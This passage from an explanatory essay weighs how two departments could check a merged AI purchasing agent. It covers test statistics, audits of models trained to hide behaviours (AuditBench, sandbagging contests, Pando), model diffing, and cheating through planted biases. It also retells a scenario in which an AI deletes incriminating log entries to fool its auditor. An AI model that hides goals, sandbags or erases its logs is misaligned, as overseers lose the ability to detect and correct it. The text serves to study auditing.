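Reviewing the training data closes part of this gap. B's side can look for examples in which the clean offer should have won under rule 2 and did not, or count how often each supplier appears. This review can catch what the examples openly teach, but it cannot easily catch an effect that no single example reveals. The amount of data is also a problem, since it took 40,000 documents to teach some of the models in *AuditBench* a single behaviour. People could read only a sample of those, and B's side would have to trust any language model that read the rest.

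### What 3,000 clean tests establish

The departments can also test the agent. Suppose they give it 3,000 orders, drawn at random from the kind it will handle, and it makes no mistakes. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of passing all 3,000 tests is (1 − p)^3000. This chance is 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.1 per cent, so the departments can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is no higher than that. A rate of 0.1 per cent would still mean about 1,000 failures in a million orders. To be equally confident that the rate is no higher than one in a million, they would need about three million tests without a failure.

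The limit also applies only to situations like those in the tests. If one order in 500 comes with an unsigned emissions certificate, 3,000 random orders contain about six of them. Even if the agent passes all six, that is compatible with a failure rate of up to 39 per cent on such orders. A situation that arises once in 100,000 orders has only a 3 per cent chance of appearing in the tests, though the agent will meet it about ten times in a million orders. The limit also depends on the grader, and doubles from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent if the grader misses half of the failures.

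A wrong exchange rate is especially hard to detect with random tests. An agent that will pay only €0.70 per kilogram saved, instead of the agreed €1, chooses wrongly only when the clean offer costs between €0.70 and €1 extra per kilogram saved. If one order in 50 falls in this range, only about 60 of the 3,000 orders can reveal the error. B's side would learn much more about the rate from a separate set of orders close to €1 per kilogram, but it also needs the random orders to find failures on ordinary ones.

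Each department should write some of the tests and keep them secret until the network is final. Otherwise the people who prepare the training material may teach the network the answers, perhaps unintentionally. The departments can exchange hashes of their test files before training starts and open the files afterwards, so neither side can invent awkward tests after seeing the result. Some failures will turn out to be disagreements about the specification, such as whether the lorry's emissions count. Secret tests lose much of their value once the other side has seen them, so each round of retraining needs new ones. Secrecy doesn't help if the agent can recognise a test and behave better during it.

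### Audits for hidden objectives

Random tests are a poor way to find a goal that somebody has trained an agent to hide. Auditors who search for one should do better. Several studies have measured how much better by training models with hidden behaviours and giving auditors limited tools and time to find them.

In *AuditBench*, researchers gave each of 56 models one of 14 behaviours, such as constant flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained the models not to admit it. The auditor was an agent running Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could chat freely with each model before making ten guesses about its behaviour, and a run succeeded if any guess was right.

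| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Changing the model's internal signals to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| Reports from an automated auditor with standard scenarios | 30.9% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's reply | 51.6% |
| Having the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Having the model continue plain text | 58.0% |

For the last three rows, a second language model generated many varied prompts. Without that help, the same three techniques did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the auditor often didn't use them. In two thirds of the runs where text continuation was available, the auditor never used it.

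The auditor's success depended heavily on how the behaviour had been trained into the model. Averaged over the tools, the auditor succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents describing the behaviour. It succeeded in 22.2 per cent on the hardest group, which had learned from sample conversations and had stricter training against confessing. Interpretability tools, which read a network's internal signals, helped on the easiest group but did slightly more harm than good on models with the stricter training. In a merger, a party that wanted to hide a behaviour would choose a training method that makes it hard to find.

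In one of the behaviours, the model gave researchers from Anthropic only positive feedback and treated everyone else normally. The auditor rarely found this by chatting with the model. When the auditor had the model write users' messages, the model kept writing as users who claimed to work for Anthropic, and the auditor then identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two versions of the model. Asking a purchasing agent to write suppliers' emails might similarly reveal a secret preference for one supplier.

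Human auditors have also struggled. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which one team prepared five models, some of which hid their abilities in certain tests. A second team had 160 person-hours to find out which. It classified one model correctly, missed one that was underperforming and accused all three innocent ones, which had odd habits meant to mislead it. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two of the five correctly, still worse than chance. Training on a single correct answer restored the full ability of every underperforming model, but it sometimes improved innocent ones too.

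The false accusations matter for a merger because a department that finds something suspicious in every candidate will never merge. The departments could use training to bring out an ability the agent already has, such as reading an emissions report properly, but training would also change the agent that both had agreed to.

Results also depend on the kind of secret. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), auditors who chose the first words of the model's reply very often uncovered the secret in two of three settings. In the third, where the model gave hints about a secret word, nearly every method failed.

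The evidence on interpretability is mixed. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by a hidden rule that used up to four of ten listed facts. An auditing program received ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others. If the model had learned to explain its rule truthfully, asking for its reasons worked as well as any interpretability tool. If it gave no explanation or a false one, the best tools, which measure how strongly each fact affects the answer, raised accuracy by only 3 to 5 percentage points. Several well-known methods gave no reliable benefit. An agent that cites emissions in its reports but decides by price would fall into the false-explanation group.

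These figures may understate what some tools can do, because training can damage the test models. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) retrained 80 of the *Pando* models by a gentler method, and the models then wrote more like the original. One interpretability tool also became better at finding the hidden rules, and it improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most.

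Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, give a reason to worry in the other direction. They used seven training methods to give small models harmless quirks, such as a fondness for Italian food, and made the quirk about equally strong each time. Interpretability tools found it much more easily in some models than in others. It was often harder to find when the researchers had blended it into the model's ordinary training instead of adding it at the end, and usually much harder still when the model had learned it by imitating another model's replies.

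Both conditions would be common in a merger. Joint training mixes the compromise with mathematics and programming problems, and one way to combine A and B is to train a new network to imitate them. The tested models had about a billion weights and simple quirks, so the result may not carry over to a purchasing agent. But it suggests that success in auditing models with a trait added at the end of training is a poor guide to how well B's side could audit a jointly trained model.

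### Comparison with the original agents

Unlike most auditors, the departments can still run A and B. Before the handover, they can present the same orders to A, B and the combined agent and compare the answers.

If A and B both prefer one offer to another, their geometric mean also ranks it higher, whatever the shares are. If the merged agent prefers the other offer, something has gone wrong, and the departments can see this without knowing either agent's goals. Orders on which A and B disagree show whether the merged agent leans too far towards one of them, but the parties have to calculate what the agreed shares imply. These comparisons can't reveal a hidden aim that A shows only in untested situations.

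Language models can help with the reading. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) describes a method that gives two models the same 1,000 real user prompts, has a third model list how each pair of answers differs, and groups the differences that recur. The departments could use this method on old orders and might find, for example, that the merged agent asks for fewer emissions reports than B did.

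*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares the probabilities behind the text as well. The method runs a fine-tuned model and its starting model on ordinary web pages and counts which word fragments the fine-tuning has made more likely. A model fine-tuned on documents about baking, for example, gives extra probability to "cake" even in unrelated text. On models with planted biases, one pass found fragments related to about a third of the biases without anyone guessing what to look for. The method needs only the models' output scores, so a party that can't interpret weights can use it. If a supplier's name became more likely in articles about football, B's side would have a reason to look at that supplier's orders. B's side would still need other methods to find the biases this one misses.

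A and B can't help check the merged agent after they have shut down, so the parties should keep frozen copies of them that own nothing and can only answer test orders. The parties could also compare the merged agent with these copies after each update, since later training can erode the compromise.

### Checking the three routes

The ways of combining the agents differ in what each side can confirm.

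| Route | What both sides can confirm | What neither can confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training on a specification | The text, the data, the code and, by repeating steps, the training itself | Which goals the network has learned, and whether approved material has tilted it |
| Shared agent under a charter | Every word of the charter, and which model is running | How the developer's training makes the model read unclear rules |
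| Averaging weights | The whole construction, by repeating the arithmetic | Which goals survived the averaging, and what either parent brought with it |

Averaging the two agents' weights is by far the easiest construction to verify, but this check is the least useful because it doesn't show how the averaged model behaves. Any hidden habit in A's weights may also survive in weaker form. B's side could ask for a record of A's training, but one may not exist. It could also measure whether the weights have moved in a suspicious direction, but this works only for traits somebody has already looked for.

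Joint training gives the parties the most to inspect. They can examine the whole training history from an agreed starting network, but they can examine that network's earlier training only if its developer kept records. Inspecting all this is expensive, so the party with more staff and computers will do more of it.

If the parties run a charter on an outside developer's model, neither side has had a chance to hide anything in the network, and both know equally little about its training. That is fairer than knowing everything about A's and nothing about B's. For parties who distrust each other, the charter is therefore the easiest of the three to check at the start. The advantage shrinks if they later fine-tune the shared agent, or if one of them knows the developer's model much better than the other.

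### Unequal skill

All these checks take skill, so they protect a less skilled party less. A party that wants to hide something needs to find only one place that the other won't examine, so the other has to cover every place. In Taylor's contest the hiders won although the two teams were about the same size. A skilled party can also better predict where a less skilled auditor will look.

Suppose A's side would catch 90 per cent of the biases that B's side tries to build into the combined agent, and B's side would catch only 20 per cent of A's. The parties have agreed on equal shares, and a successful bias would raise the cheater's share to two thirds. If the only penalty for being caught is returning to the agreed terms, A's side loses nothing by trying and succeeds 80 per cent of the time. B's side should then expect a share of 0.2 × 1/2 + 0.8 × 1/3, or about 37 per cent. The same attempt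 by B's side would succeed 10 per cent of the time.

An honest A loses too, like an honest seller whose used car a buyer can't inspect, because B's side may demand more than half as compensation or refuse to merge.

In their sequel to *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project imagine such a contest between two AIs that officials have ordered to test each other. Agent-4, which is more capable and secretly hostile, deletes incriminating entries from its logs beforehand and draws attention to its rival's most suspicious moments. The experts who read the results can't reach a clear verdict, but the president shuts Agent-4 down anyway. The story's author also notes that an honest AI has an advantage because a false account has holes in it, but this only helps if someone on the other side can find them.

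Ngo doubted that even equally intelligent agents could read each other's goals, because the effort that goes into deception grows along with the effort to detect it. Examining how an AI behaved when it was less capable is also inconclusive, because if its behaviour has improved since then, it may have changed sincerely or become better at hiding what it wants.

The weaker side has some defences. The most successful tools in *AuditBench* worked through text alone, so a party that knows little about interpretability could still use them. A stronger auditor than Claude Haiku 4.5 might also do better with the same tools. B's side could hire an outside auditor, if a capable one exists that has no stake in the result. It could also insist on a simpler agent, such as one that fills in a short form for every order so that ordinary software can recompute the choice from price and emissions. Such an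 agent would handle fewer kinds of order, and the two sides would have to decide the rest themselves.
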